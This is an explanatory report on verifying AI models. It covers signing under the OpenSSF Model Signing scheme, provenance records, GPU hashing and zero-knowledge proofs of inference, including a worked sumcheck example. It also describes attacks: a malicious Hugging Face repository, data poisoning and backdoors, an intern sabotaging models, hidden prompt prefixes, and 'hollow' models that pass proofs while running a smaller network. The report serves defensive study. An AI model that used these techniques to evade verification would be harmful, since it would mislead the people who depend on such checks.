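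Pinning would not have helped anyone who chose the wrong repository, because they would have pinned the malicious script. The attackers could also change the command on the text-sharing site without making a new commit. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical script, all uploaded under another account on 24 April. One used the name of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a well-known Chinese model.

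The reported 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours amount to nearly four every second. The suspicion that the attackers inflated this figure is supported by the repository's likes. Of the 667 likes, 657 came from accounts whose names followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Attackers have good reason to inflate both numbers because high counts make a new repository look trustworthy.

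Even an accurate download count would be a poor estimate of the number of victims. A single project that depends on a model can account for thousands of downloads if its cloud software fetches the model at every start. In this case, a download also did no harm unless somebody ran the script on a Windows machine. HiddenLayer does not say how many computers the malware infected. The number of requests for the command on the text-sharing site would be a better estimate, although it would include requests from researchers' test machines.

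A download count can also be too low, because a company may download a model once to its own server and then share it with hundreds of employees.

Reports about the ai-forever models describe their use in downloads, developers and apps without explaining how these figures relate. Legit Security counted more than 250,000 downloads across the account's models, and its headline mentions tens of thousands of developers. The Information, citing Legit Security's co-founder, reported that hundreds of thousands of apps relied on the models. The download total shows that many programs might have been at risk, but the number that would have fetched an attacker's files depends on how many still used the old name without pinning a revision.

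## Model signing in NVIDIA's and Google's catalogues

Pinning a model's hash protects dependants from a stranger who takes over the publisher's name, but it also blocks the publisher's own corrections. If the publisher digitally signs every new revision, dependants can accept any revision with that signature and reject a stranger's. NVIDIA has signed models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and Google has tried out signing on Kaggle.

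NVIDIA's and Google's catalogues both use OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, which develops security tools for open-source software. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, who work for Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, presented it in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

### How signing works

The signing program hashes each file in the model, including the configuration and any code. It lists the file paths and hashes in a manifest, then signs the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that signing each file separately would be worse because an attacker could combine genuine files from different versions, and each would still pass verification. A manifest also lets users check only the files they need, for example when a repository has the same weights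 in two formats and they use only one.

The program signs the manifest with a private key, which the publisher keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce a valid one without the private key. The program saves the manifest and the signature in a small separate file, so the model's files don't change.

The specification lets publishers choose which key to use. A publisher can create a key pair and distribute the public key, or get a certificate in which a certificate authority confirms whose key it is. Either way, the publisher usually has to protect the private key for years.

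Sigstore, a signing service first built for ordinary software, avoids this. The publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a public log that accepts additions but no changes. The signature file includes a proof of the log entry, so people who depend on the model can still check the signature after the certificate has expired.

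Whoever verifies a model has to state whose signature they expect. With Sigstore, they name an account and the company that vouches for it. The verification program checks that the signature is valid and belongs to that account. It then hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the manifest.

Take a toy model with two files. The configuration file contains only the word "hello", and the weights file only the word "world".

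| File | SHA-256 hash begins |
|---|---|
| config.json | 2cf24dba |
| weights.bin | 486ea462 |

The publisher signs this manifest. If someone then changes one byte of config.json so that it reads "Hello", the signature is still valid because the manifest hasn't changed. But the file's hash now begins 185f8db3 and no longer matches the manifest, so verification fails even though the weights still match.

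An attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match. If the attacker signed the new manifest with their own account, that signature would be valid, and only a dependant that checks who signed it would notice. In a similar test, Red Hat signed IBM's language model Granite, deleted the model's configuration file, and got a "signature mismatch" error.

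### NGC, Kaggle and Hugging Face

NVIDIA signs each model just before publishing it and puts a "Signed" badge on the model's page. Its statements about how many models it has signed conflict. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that it has signed all NVIDIA-published models in the catalogue since March 2025. But in December 2025, NVIDIA's white paper on the security of its business software still said that the company had "started" signing models and aimed to sign all of them eventually. Perhaps NVIDIA signs every new model and has not finished signing the older ones, or the white paper is out of date.

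NVIDIA illustrates the badge with Llama 3.1, a model made by Meta. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published those files. It is not evidence that they match what Meta released, since NVIDIA would have signed an altered copy the same way if it had received one.

Users have to check the signatures themselves. NVIDIA sells many models as NIM containers, packages that download a model and run it. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, NIM automatically compares the downloaded files with checksums. To check the signature separately, the user looks up the model's version inside the container, downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs the verification program.

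This procedure has two weaknesses. It checks a second copy of the model, so the user still relies on NIM's checksums for the copy that runs. The procedure also fetches the certificate from the same NGC service as the model, so an intruder who controlled NGC could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and the check would succeed. Users can avoid the second weakness by saving the certificate once and using that copy for later checks.

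Google tried to spare Kaggle publishers the work of signing their models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which publishers upload models as usual and Kaggle signs them automatically. Kaggle gets a short-lived certificate from Sigstore for the publisher's account, stores the signature with the model and shows the signature's status on the model's page. It also controls which users may sign for an organisation. OpenSSF says in one place that it has integrated signing into Kaggle, but elsewhere calls this an experiment. Kaggle does not appear to have announced a general release.

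Signing at upload does not detect earlier tampering. If someone alters the weights on the publisher's servers before upload, Kaggle signs the altered version. Google (2025) recommends signing during training instead, then checking the signature at upload and before every use.

On Hugging Face, publishers can add a signature to their repository like any other file. IBM signs its Granite models and lists the signer's expected identity on its own website, where an intruder at Hugging Face could not change it. IBM calls the feature experimental.

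Hugging Face did not sign uploads in 2025, according to ralphbean's proposal on the signing project's GitHub page, *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*. The project planned to approach Hugging Face about doing so. Red Hat also said it hoped for integration with Hugging Face. Hugging Face evidently did not require signatures in 2025, though it may have added support for them since.

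NVIDIA, OpenSSF and IBM give no figures for how many models have OMS signatures or how many users check them. The number of users who check would be more informative, because a signature protects only the people who verify it. The software also seems to be at an early stage. Maruseac and colleagues called the specification "ready for adoption today", but Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the main program for using it, was still labelled "Alpha" four months later.

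### What a valid signature does not show

A valid signature shows that a particular identity signed these exact files. Even a publisher with secure servers can sign a model that it trained on bad data, tested carelessly or deliberately backdoored. Google therefore goes too far in claiming that signing "guarantees that each model user can trust the model" if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

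*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats a signature as support for a claim by a named party. People who rely on a model decide whose claims to believe, and can stop trusting a party that turns out to have lied. The paper states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

The people behind the fake OpenAI repository could have signed it with a throwaway GitHub account. A victim who copied the expected identity from the model card would have seen the verification succeed.

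*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a paper on faster verification, mentions an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's models. Verification reveals sabotage that happens after a company signs a model, but not sabotage during training, because the company signs a model that has already been sabotaged.

Signatures on old versions also remain valid, so an attacker who controls a mirror could deliver a genuine but outdated version with a known fault, and it would pass verification. Anyone relying on the model therefore still has to check which version they received.

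### Records of how a model was made

A provenance record is a signed statement about where a model came from, such as which data and base model its developer used. Usually the only evidence for it is the developer's word. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes having the training machine produce the record instead.

Suppose a company adapts an existing language model to answer customers' e-mails. The Atlas prototype first hashes the base model and the training data. The training then runs in a secure enclave. When it finishes, Atlas hashes the new model and uses a key from the enclave to sign a record of the inputs, the program and the result.

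The new record also contains the hash of the record for each input. If the base model has its own record, a verifier can follow these hashes back from the finished model to the original data. If anyone changed an earlier record, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the later record. Atlas keeps the records in an extended version of Sigstore's log.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on BERT, a small language model, and on a model that ranks search results. Atlas lengthened training by less than 8% in every test. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and reusing earlier results cut it by up to half.

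Spoczynski and colleagues call these measurements preliminary. They reveal little about the overhead for large models, because the prototype's enclaves ran on Intel's general-purpose processors, while developers train large models on graphics processors. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that attestation for graphics processors is still difficult. They also argue that the design is secure but do not test it with attacks.

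Atlas relies on the people who run the log and the verification service, and on enclave hardware without known flaws. It does not cover physical attacks on the machines. Even a complete chain only identifies the data that went into a model, so if someone had poisoned the data before Atlas first recorded it, the model would be bad even though the record was accurate.

### Faster checks of large models

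CoSAI recommends verifying a model just before loading it, because someone may have changed the files on disk since the download. Hashing a large model for this check takes time. Gan and Ghodsi needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights and takes up 8.6 gigabytes. At that rate, the 131-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1 on NGC would take more than six minutes to hash each time a program loaded it.

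An ordinary SHA-256 computation processes a file in order because each step needs the result of the previous one. Gan and Ghodsi's program, Sentry, splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many blocks at once on a graphics processor. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until a single hash remains. A change to any block still changes the final hash.

Sentry's largest speedup over hashing on an ordinary processor was 269-fold, for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a newer hash method. With SHA-256, Sentry was only 1.1 to 30 times as fast, because many ordinary processors have special instructions for that method. Signing the hash took about 9 milliseconds. Sentry's most efficient version needed 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL, or 0.6% of the model's size.

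The comparison probably overstates Sentry's speed advantage, since the ordinary processor hashed each model sequentially. The OMS program can already split large files into parts and hash them separately, which should narrow the gap. Sentry also works only on NVIDIA's graphics processors. The largest model in the tests, GPT2-XL, is small by current standards.

Sentry hashes the weights after they are loaded into GPU memory, so it detects changes made to them on the user's disk. It doesn't cover the repository's Python code, which needs a separate check. The publisher also has to use Sentry's hashing method, because an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the file would not match.

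### Identities, logs and stolen keys

A signature is only as reliable as whoever vouches for the signer's identity. The specification lets publishers choose who does this, and they have made different choices.

| Who vouches for the signer | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher, with its own certificate | NVIDIA | Dependants need a safe way to get the certificate |
| The publisher, with its own login service | IBM | Dependants need to know that the service is really the publisher's |
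| Google, GitHub or Microsoft | Sigstore's standard option | A login does not show that the person represents a company |
| The hub | Kaggle's prototype | A hacked or dishonest hub could sign as any of its publishers |

CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model, but this is true only if somebody other than the hub vouches for the signer. Hub identities can also have the same problem as model names. If a hub identifies signers by account name and lets a stranger register a deleted name, the stranger can sign as the old publisher.

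Sigstore's public log allows anyone to find a forged signature, such as one a rogue employee makes in the company's name, but it does not prevent the forgery. Sigstore advises publishers to watch the log for entries under their own identity, though a small publisher probably won't.

A company can run a private log instead, which would keep its unreleased models secret but also prevent outsiders from checking for suspicious entries. When a publisher signs with its own key or certificate, as NVIDIA does, the signature file has no log entry, according to Red Hat's description of the format. Someone who stole NVIDIA's key could therefore sign models without leaving a public trace.

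Neither Maruseac and colleagues nor CoSAI set out a procedure for revoking a stolen key. If a long-lived key were stolen, the publisher would have to warn every dependant, issue a new certificate and re-sign all its genuine models. Until a dependant heard about the theft, its software would accept models signed by the thief. NVIDIA's instructions for verifying a model do not include checking whether the certificate is still valid.

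CoSAI describes short-lived certificates as an emerging standard, partly because attackers can misuse leaked keys. A key stolen from a Sigstore user becomes useless when its certificate expires, usually before the thief can do much with it. A thief who takes over the user's GitHub account is more dangerous, because they can get new certificates until the owner recovers the account. The log would show when each signature was made, so downstream users could reject only those made while the account was compromised. Someone would still have to tell them the dates, which the hub could do by marking the affected revisions.

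### Should a hub refuse unsigned models?

CoSAI suggests that hubs could reject models with invalid or incomplete signatures, or with files that the manifest does not list. This would affect only publishers who sign, so it is a much smaller step than requiring everyone to sign.

The best argument for requiring signatures is that an attacker can delete them. While most models are unsigned, a missing signature looks normal, and many dependants will use the model anyway. If every model on the hub were signed, a missing signature would be a clear warning, and download software could check signatures by default. Signing with Sigstore takes one command, so each publisher would have little work to do.

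Attackers could comply with a signing requirement in a minute, but for some other publishers, running the command would be the easiest part. A researcher who publishes under a pseudonym may not want a permanent public record that links a model to their e-mail address. Someone who cannot use Google, GitHub or Microsoft would have to manage a signing key. Many older repositories no longer have an active owner, and removing them for lack of a signature would break products that depend on them.

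A requirement to sign models could also hurt small publishers who comply. CoSAI expects producers with good security practices to gain trust and a larger market share. If companies respond by accepting only signatures they recognise, they will reject a student's excellent model even if its signature is valid.

Automatic signing by the hub would remove most of the burden, but the signatures would add little. They would confirm which account uploaded a file, which the hub already records, and help users detect changes made after the upload.

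A better rule would reject broken signatures and require publishers to keep signing once they start, while still accepting unsigned models from publishers who have never signed. If a repository's earlier revisions had IBM's signature, the hub would reject a new revision without it unless IBM confirmed the change by another route. A thief who took over IBM's hub account could then not publish under IBM's name without also taking over its signing identity.

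Companies can be stricter about what they run themselves. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a tool that checks model signatures in Kubernetes, the software many companies use to run programs across groups of machines. In ralphbean's proposal, a company's security team checks the signatures that come with a model and adds its own. A separate quality team tests the model and signs the results, and the company's servers run only models that both teams have signed. The servers don't check for the original publisher's signature, so a company could run a student's unsigned model if both teams approved it.

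## OpenGradient: a hub that offers proofs of inference

A signature ties a model's files to a publisher, but it doesn't help a customer who never receives the files, such as a shop that pays another company to run its image classifier. OpenGradient offers evidence about the computation itself. It is a network of computers that run AI models and record the results on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Anyone can upload models to its Model Hub, and the network can run them and supply a mathematical proof or a hardware attestation with the output.

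### Uploads, releases and modes

According to OpenGradient's *Model Hub*, a publisher signs in with an e-mail account or a cryptocurrency wallet and uploads a model without needing anyone's approval. Each repository contains numbered releases, such as 1.00 and 1.01, and old releases remain usable after the publisher adds new ones.

The files go to Walrus, a decentralized storage system that identifies each file by a blob ID based on its contents. A request for a blob ID therefore works like a pinned request on Hugging Face, but the files returned for the newest release under a model's name can change when a new release comes out.

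The hub accepts files in any format, but the network only runs models in ONNX, a format that stores a model's calculations and weights so that different programs can run them. The shop's classifier, custom-resnet50d, is a PyTorch model, so someone would have to convert it first. The converted file would have a new hash, so a signature on the original wouldn't cover it. The shop would have to trust whoever converted the file, or repeat the conversion and compare the results.

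OpenGradient offers three modes of inference:

| Mode | Evidence for the customer | Added cost, according to OpenGradient |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | A signature | None |
| ZKML | A zero-knowledge proof | 1,000 to 10,000 times the cost of inference |
| LLM | An attestation from a secure enclave | Negligible |

Vanilla mode offers about as much assurance as an ordinary hosting company. The signature shows who sent the answer but not what they ran, and OpenGradient lists the mode as having no verification guarantees. Anyone who wants a proof has to choose a mode that produces one.

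The network returns the output before checking the proof, which keeps responses fast. However, if a program trades on the output immediately, the network will detect an invalid proof only after the trade. Customers who need the guarantee have to wait for the check.

These descriptions all come from OpenGradient, and they are not entirely consistent. The Model Hub page describes ONNX models as "immediately available for on-chain inference", while OpenGradient's overview lists on-chain execution as "Coming Soon" and under development on a test network. That label may apply only to direct calls from smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). Neither page gives the number of models stored, requests served or proofs checked, so it is unclear how much the hub is used.

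There is also little independent evidence that such services exist at scale. In *Hollow-LLM Attack*, Gong, Liu and Li (2026) knew of no company that sold real-time proofs of language-model replies. OpenGradient doesn't claim to sell them. It uses enclaves for language models and recommends proofs for high-stakes models, such as one that decides when to liquidate a loan.

### What a proof of inference establishes

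A proof of inference involves five things:

- A, the model's architecture, which is public.
- Com(W), a commitment to the weights W. The provider publishes it once and can't later switch to different weights without the mismatch showing.
- x, the input.
- y, the output.
- π, the proof.

The provider runs the model on x, returns y, and then computes π. The customer, or an auditor, runs a program that accepts or rejects:

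Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π)

The program accepts if there are weights that match the commitment and make the architecture produce y from x. An invalid claim has a negligible chance of passing. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

Anyone with the weights could check y by repeating the calculation. Many proof systems for language models avoid this with the sumcheck protocol, in which a prover convinces a verifier of the value of a large sum without the verifier adding it up. A language model mostly multiplies numbers and adds the products, so a proof system can turn each layer into a claim about such a sum. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol, which a small example can illustrate.

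Take the function h(a, b) = a + 2b + 3ab. The prover claims that its values for the four combinations of a and b, where each is 0 or 1, add up to 9.

1. The prover leaves a open, adds up over b, and sends the result, q₁(z) = 5z + 2. The verifier checks that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = 2 + 7 = 9.
2. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 4, and computes q₁(4) = 22. The prover now has to justify 22.
3. The prover sends q₂(z) = 14z + 4, which should equal h(4, z). The verifier checks that q₂(0) + q₂(1) = 4 + 18 = 22.
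4. The verifier picks a random number for b, say 3. It computes q₂(3) = 46 and compares this with h(4, 3) = 4 + 6 + 36 = 46. The two match, so it accepts.

If the prover had claimed 10, it could have passed the first check with a false line such as 6z + 2. But at the verifier's random number, 4, the false line gives 26 where the true one gives 22, so the prover would have to defend another false value in the next round. Two different lines cross at most once, and the prover avoids this only if the verifier picks the point where they cross. Real systems make that very unlikely by drawing the random number from an enormous range.

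Adding up four values directly would have been quicker. The advantage comes with larger sums, because the protocol takes only one round per variable, so a sum of about a billion terms needs 30 rounds. In the last step, the verifier needs the function's value at a single point. This value depends on the secret weights, so the prover supplies the value along with evidence that it agrees with Com(W). The prover can also derive the "random" numbers by hashing its own messages, which lets it produce the whole proof without exchanging messages with the verifier.

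For the steps of a model that are not sums of products, the prover shows that each input and its output appear together in a public table.

This method needs exact arithmetic, but companies normally run language models with rounded decimals, whose last digits can depend on the hardware and the order of the additions. The provider therefore has to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) built such a version of Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese language model with 32 billion weights. Its most likely next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The proof covers the whole-number version, so evaluators would have to test that version separately. Solberg tested whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models, and they scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test.

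The customer also has to know where the commitment came from. If the provider supplies it, the proof only shows that the provider used the weights it chose to commit to. Solberg proposes that a public registry list the commitment when the publisher releases the model. A model hub would be a natural place for this, because it already lists the files anyone needs to recompute the commitment. The registry would also have to list the tables and rounding rules, because a provider free to choose them could change the model's answers without changing its weights.

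A provider can also secretly add instructions before the customer's prompt and produce a correct proof for the longer text, so Solberg's verifier needs the complete input. His proof also covers the rule for when a reply ends, because a provider could otherwise cut an answer short and prove only the part it sent.

### Secure enclaves and forwarded prompts

A secure enclave provides evidence with much less computation. When a program starts in the enclave, the processor hashes it and signs an attestation containing the hash, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected program's hash. If that program loads a model only after checking the hash of the model's weights, the attestation covers the model too. Gong and colleagues report that several NVIDIA graphics processors, including the H100 and B200, can run language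 models this way with a modest loss of speed.

Customers have to trust the manufacturer to protect its keys and to have built the isolation correctly, and they have to trust whoever decides which programs are approved. Attackers have broken enclaves by exploiting faults in the processor's built-in software or by observing side effects such as timing. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways for governments and others to monitor, verify or control how companies run AI models. Fifteen had some commercial technology behind them, but Ansari judged none adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

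OpenGradient has two kinds of node for language models. Local nodes run open models on their own hardware. Proxy nodes receive a prompt in an enclave and forward it to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs its model in its own data centre.

An attestation from a proxy node can show, at most, that a known program received the prompt, sent it to OpenAI's address and returned the reply unchanged. It provides no evidence about the model OpenAI ran. If OpenAI answered some requests with a smaller model than the customer requested, every attestation would still be valid. With a proxy node, only the forwarding runs inside the enclave, although OpenGradient describes its enclave method as running inference there.

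This evidence could still let a customer of an automated financial adviser check which prompt the adviser's operator had sent and whether the operator had altered the reply. The enclave also hides the prompt from the people who run the node, though not from OpenAI. Evidence about the model itself would have to come from OpenAI.

### What proofs cost

The first systems that could prove the output of a language model were slow. Gong and colleagues cite zkLLM, from 2024, which took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, and zkGPT, from 2025, which took about 25 seconds for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The zkLLM proof was only about 200 kilobytes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that in a test on Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove an output and 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

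Sanjaya and colleagues compared zkGPT with ordinary inference on the same 192-core machine. Generating the response took 94.55 milliseconds, and the proof for 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. This ratio is within the range OpenGradient gives for its own proofs.

One reason was that zkGPT builds a single proof for the whole model and gets no faster beyond 16 threads. *zkComposer* splits the model into groups of layers and the input into groups of tokens, then proves the parts in parallel. Each part ends with a commitment to the numbers it passes on, and the next part must start from the same commitment. Otherwise, a provider could prove each part correctly while changing the numbers passed between them. The method was up to 6.84 times as fast as zkGPT. If that speedup applied to the 64-token test, the proof would still take about 22 seconds, more than 200 times as long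 as the response.

Two systems from November 2026 handle far larger models. Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at two universities and the cryptography company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100. The other system, Solberg's Sable, proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor.

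| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time compared with inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proof size | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check the proof on one processor core or thread | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Sable's lower overhead doesn't mean it is more efficient than FlashProve. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, which many companies use to run models, while Solberg compared Sable with his own program for running the whole-number model. FlashProve also has to hide the model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal enough information to reconstruct all of a secret model's weights.

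Neither system is ready for an ordinary chatbot. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research prototype and has announced no plan to add it to its commercial services. When the researchers compared 192 replies from a normally run model with the whole-number version's most likely tokens, no reply matched at every position. A company therefore can't simply add exact proofs to its existing service. FlashProve has a more lenient option that accepts some deviations from the model's preferred tokens, but it gives a weaker guarantee. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights.

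Other developers claim to have solved some of these problems. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) says his system can prove replies from models run in the normal way, with rounded decimals and random choices between likely tokens. Song is an independent researcher, and his fullest test used a model with only 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds. The start-up Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second but has not published its code. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, notes that Attestable calls these alpha results.

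### Would 100 tokens take 25 hours?

A published estimate that proving a 100-token reply would take 25 hours may come from the 15 minutes for zkLLM, because 100 times 15 minutes is 25 hours. Language models produce one token at a time, so it seems natural to count a separate proof for each.

However, the prover can wait until the reply is finished. A model's prediction at each position depends only on the tokens before it, which are all known by then. The prover can therefore run the whole text through the model in one pass and compare each prediction with the token that followed. With a 20-token prompt and a 100-token reply, Solberg's method needs one pass over 119 positions, since the model never has to read the last token.

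The estimate is therefore much too high for any system that can prove a sequence of this length in a single pass. According to Solberg's comparison of Sable with zkLLM, the 15 minutes would already have covered about 2,000 tokens. Tests of FlashProve also support the single-pass argument, because Ticong reports no measurable difference in speed between checking one token of a reply and checking all of them.

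Even a short reply can wait minutes for its proof, because FlashProve reaches its top speed by proving 24 texts of 1,024 tokens together, which takes about three minutes and 40 seconds. A provider could send the reply immediately and the proof later, or prove only the replies that an auditor selects. Solberg puts the cost of a proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. That price might be acceptable for an occasional audit or a loan decision, but probably not for every chatbot message.

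### Large models that do little work

Gong and colleagues showed that a valid proof doesn't establish that a model of the advertised size did the work. For example, a company could advertise a model with 70 billion weights, keep the weights secret and publish a commitment to them. If the company is dishonest, it can choose weights that make much of the model contribute nothing, so that the full model always gives the same answers as a much smaller one inside it. The company then runs only the small model for customers. When somebody asks for a proof, it produces a valid one for the large model, because the large model would have given the same answer.

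Gong and colleagues tested this with a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They ran a model with 6 layers but declared one with 12 layers and twice the width. An honest model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long as the small one to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to write the reply. The hollow model was as fast as the small one, and its proofs were still valid.

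The proof system worked as intended in these tests. It correctly established that the committed weights produce y from x, but this does not measure the model's size or the provider's effort.

Auditing only some replies makes proofs affordable, but it also makes this kind of fraud worthwhile, because the provider can save a larger share of its costs. Suppose an honest reply costs 3 units, a hollow one costs 1, and a proof costs 216, which is 72 times the honest reply. If every reply needs a proof, cheating lowers the total from 219 to 217, a saving of less than 1%. If only one reply in 1,000 needs a proof, cheating lowers the average cost from about 3.2 units to 1.2, a saving of 62%.

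The paper's reviewers doubted that providers would have much reason to exaggerate a model's size in this way. Customers usually care about the quality of the answers, and a hollow model's answers are only as good as the small model's. Customers would probably notice a large exaggeration, and a small one would save the provider little. The attack seems most plausible where the price depends on the advertised size and customers find quality hard to judge.

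There is no simple technical fix. A provider could prove that its weights are not all zero, but other choices of weights would also waste most of the architecture. Auditors could test the service with difficult prompts, or require the provider to run the model in an enclave.

Gong and colleagues exclude published weights from the attack. If the weights are on a hub, anyone can recompute the commitment and compare it with the one in the proof, which would differ if the provider had used hollow weights. Somebody could upload a hollow model, but other users could inspect its weights and test it. Customers of a published model can also compare a service's outputs statistically with those of a reference copy, which takes much less computation than a proof but gives a less certain answer.

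Published weights also make proofs easier to build, because the proofs don't have to hide the weights. A proof like Sable's would be enough if whoever checks it is allowed to see the prompt and the reply. OpenGradient's hub is therefore better suited to proofs than a service with secret weights. A company that keeps its weights secret could let an independent evaluator test the model and publish the results with the commitment.

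### Storage that nobody can take down

OpenGradient says that models on its hub can't be "taken down, censored, or lost" if a cloud provider changes its terms. This claim is about Walrus, where the files are stored, and the Model Hub page does not explain who pays to keep a file there or for how long. If the claim is true, Walrus solves a problem that pinning does not, because a file's blob ID would continue to work even if the publisher wanted to delete the model.

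The same property makes it impossible to recall a model. Suppose DentalAI, the invented company whose model finds cavities, discovers that the model misses them in children's teeth. On an ordinary hub, it could delete the model, and clinics whose software fetches it at every start would soon notice that it failed to load. With permanent storage, DentalAI can upload a corrected release, but software that requests the old file will still get it, and the clinics may never hear about the fault.

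The problem is worse if the publisher doesn't want to withdraw the model. Somebody might upload a model designed to produce illegal images, or a file with malicious code. The hub accepts any format, including those that can run code when a user loads them, and the Model Hub page mentions no malware scanning or procedure for reporting a model. Removing a model from an ordinary hub stops new users from finding and downloading it there, though it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. Permanent storage is meant to prevent such removal.

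A hub could protect people who already depend on a model without giving up all control, because storing a file, listing it and running it are separate services. It could leave the file on Walrus for existing users while removing it from search results, adding a warning and refusing to run it. Anyone with the blob ID could still fetch the file, but most people would never come across it. Someone would have to decide which models to treat this way, but OpenGradient promotes the absence of gatekeepers as an advantage and describes no one with that role. The decision might fall to the operators of individual nodes, and if one refused to run a model, another could still run it.

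### ERC-7992

Aryaethn, a developer who publishes under this name, has proposed a way to withdraw a model without deleting its files. Aryaethn (2025), in *ERC-7992*, drafted a standard for smart contracts on Ethereum, the blockchain where most of them run. It describes a public registry of commitments to models and a common method for checking proofs against them. The registry gives each model a number and stores:

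- a hash of its weights and architecture
- a hash of the calculation in the form that the proof system uses
- a hash of the key needed to check proofs
- the name of the proof system
- optionally, a link to more information.

An insurance contract could use this to pay farmers when a particular model classifies a satellite image of their land as flooded. Someone runs the model outside the blockchain and submits the output, a hash that commits them to the image, and a proof. The verifier looks up the model's number and checks the proof against the stored commitment. If the check fails, the transaction fails too. The hash should include a single-use number so that nobody can submit the same proof twice. The proof doesn't show that the image is genuine, so the insurer would need other evidence for that.

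The model's owner can effectively recall it by marking it as deprecated, after which the verifier must reject every proof that refers to it. The files stay where they are, but the contracts that rely on the registry stop accepting the model's outputs. If DentalAI's model were in such a registry, the company could stop insurers from paying claims based on the faulty version.

Only the owner can do this. A security researcher who discovers a backdoor has to persuade the owner to act, and an owner who planted it will refuse. An honest owner could also cause harm by deprecating a model just before farmers submit their claims. The draft lets developers assign the owner's powers to different roles, so a registry could require a committee's agreement, but the draft does not make this mandatory.

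The draft also lets each registry choose whether owners can replace a commitment while keeping the model's number, as long as the registry documents its choice. If a registry allows this, the number can come to refer to a different model, like the label "main" on Hugging Face, and a contract that checks only the number could start accepting that model. Aryaethn advises developers to pin the commitment's hashes as well as the number.

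The draft includes sample code, but the function that should check the proof is a placeholder that always returns "true". If a developer used the code unchanged for the flood insurance, anyone could collect a payment with an invented proof.

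## Hugging Face Inference Providers: one model served by many companies

Proofs of inference are still too slow for most chatbot messages, so people who use a hosted model usually take the operator's word for what it runs. On Hugging Face, that operator may change from one request to the next. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers* describes a service that passes requests to 18 inference providers, which run models on their own machines and sell the outputs. They include Groq, Together, Fireworks and Hugging Face itself. Several often offer the same model under the same name.

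### How a request reaches a provider

A developer sends Hugging Face a prompt and a model name, such as openai/gpt-oss-120b. Hugging Face's router chooses a provider, forwards the prompt and returns the reply. By default, it chooses the provider that generates the most tokens per second. The developer can add ":cheapest" to the model's name to get the lowest price per output token, ":preferred" to follow their own ranking, or a provider's name to use that provider. With automatic selection, the router switches to another provider if it has flagged the usual one as unavailable.

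A program can therefore get replies from different companies on different days, even if its code hasn't changed. Hugging Face has also changed the default. In an older version of its *Inference Providers documentation*, automatic selection followed the user's own ranking instead of speed.

To offer a model, a provider registers its own name for the model alongside the name on the hub. According to Hugging Face's *How to be registered as an inference provider on the Hub?*, the provider also specifies the type of task and whether the model is live. The registration form has no field for a revision, a hash of the weights, or the precision (the number of bits used to store each weight). A developer can pin a commit when downloading a model but has no equivalent when calling a provider.

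Hugging Face tests each registered model every six hours. The provider has to respond in the right format and start its reply within five seconds. Language models also have to handle tool calls, which are requests for a program to run a function such as a web search. If a provider fails, Hugging Face removes it temporarily and tests it again every hour. These checks don't compare the replies with the output of the published weights, so a provider could pass while serving a much smaller model.

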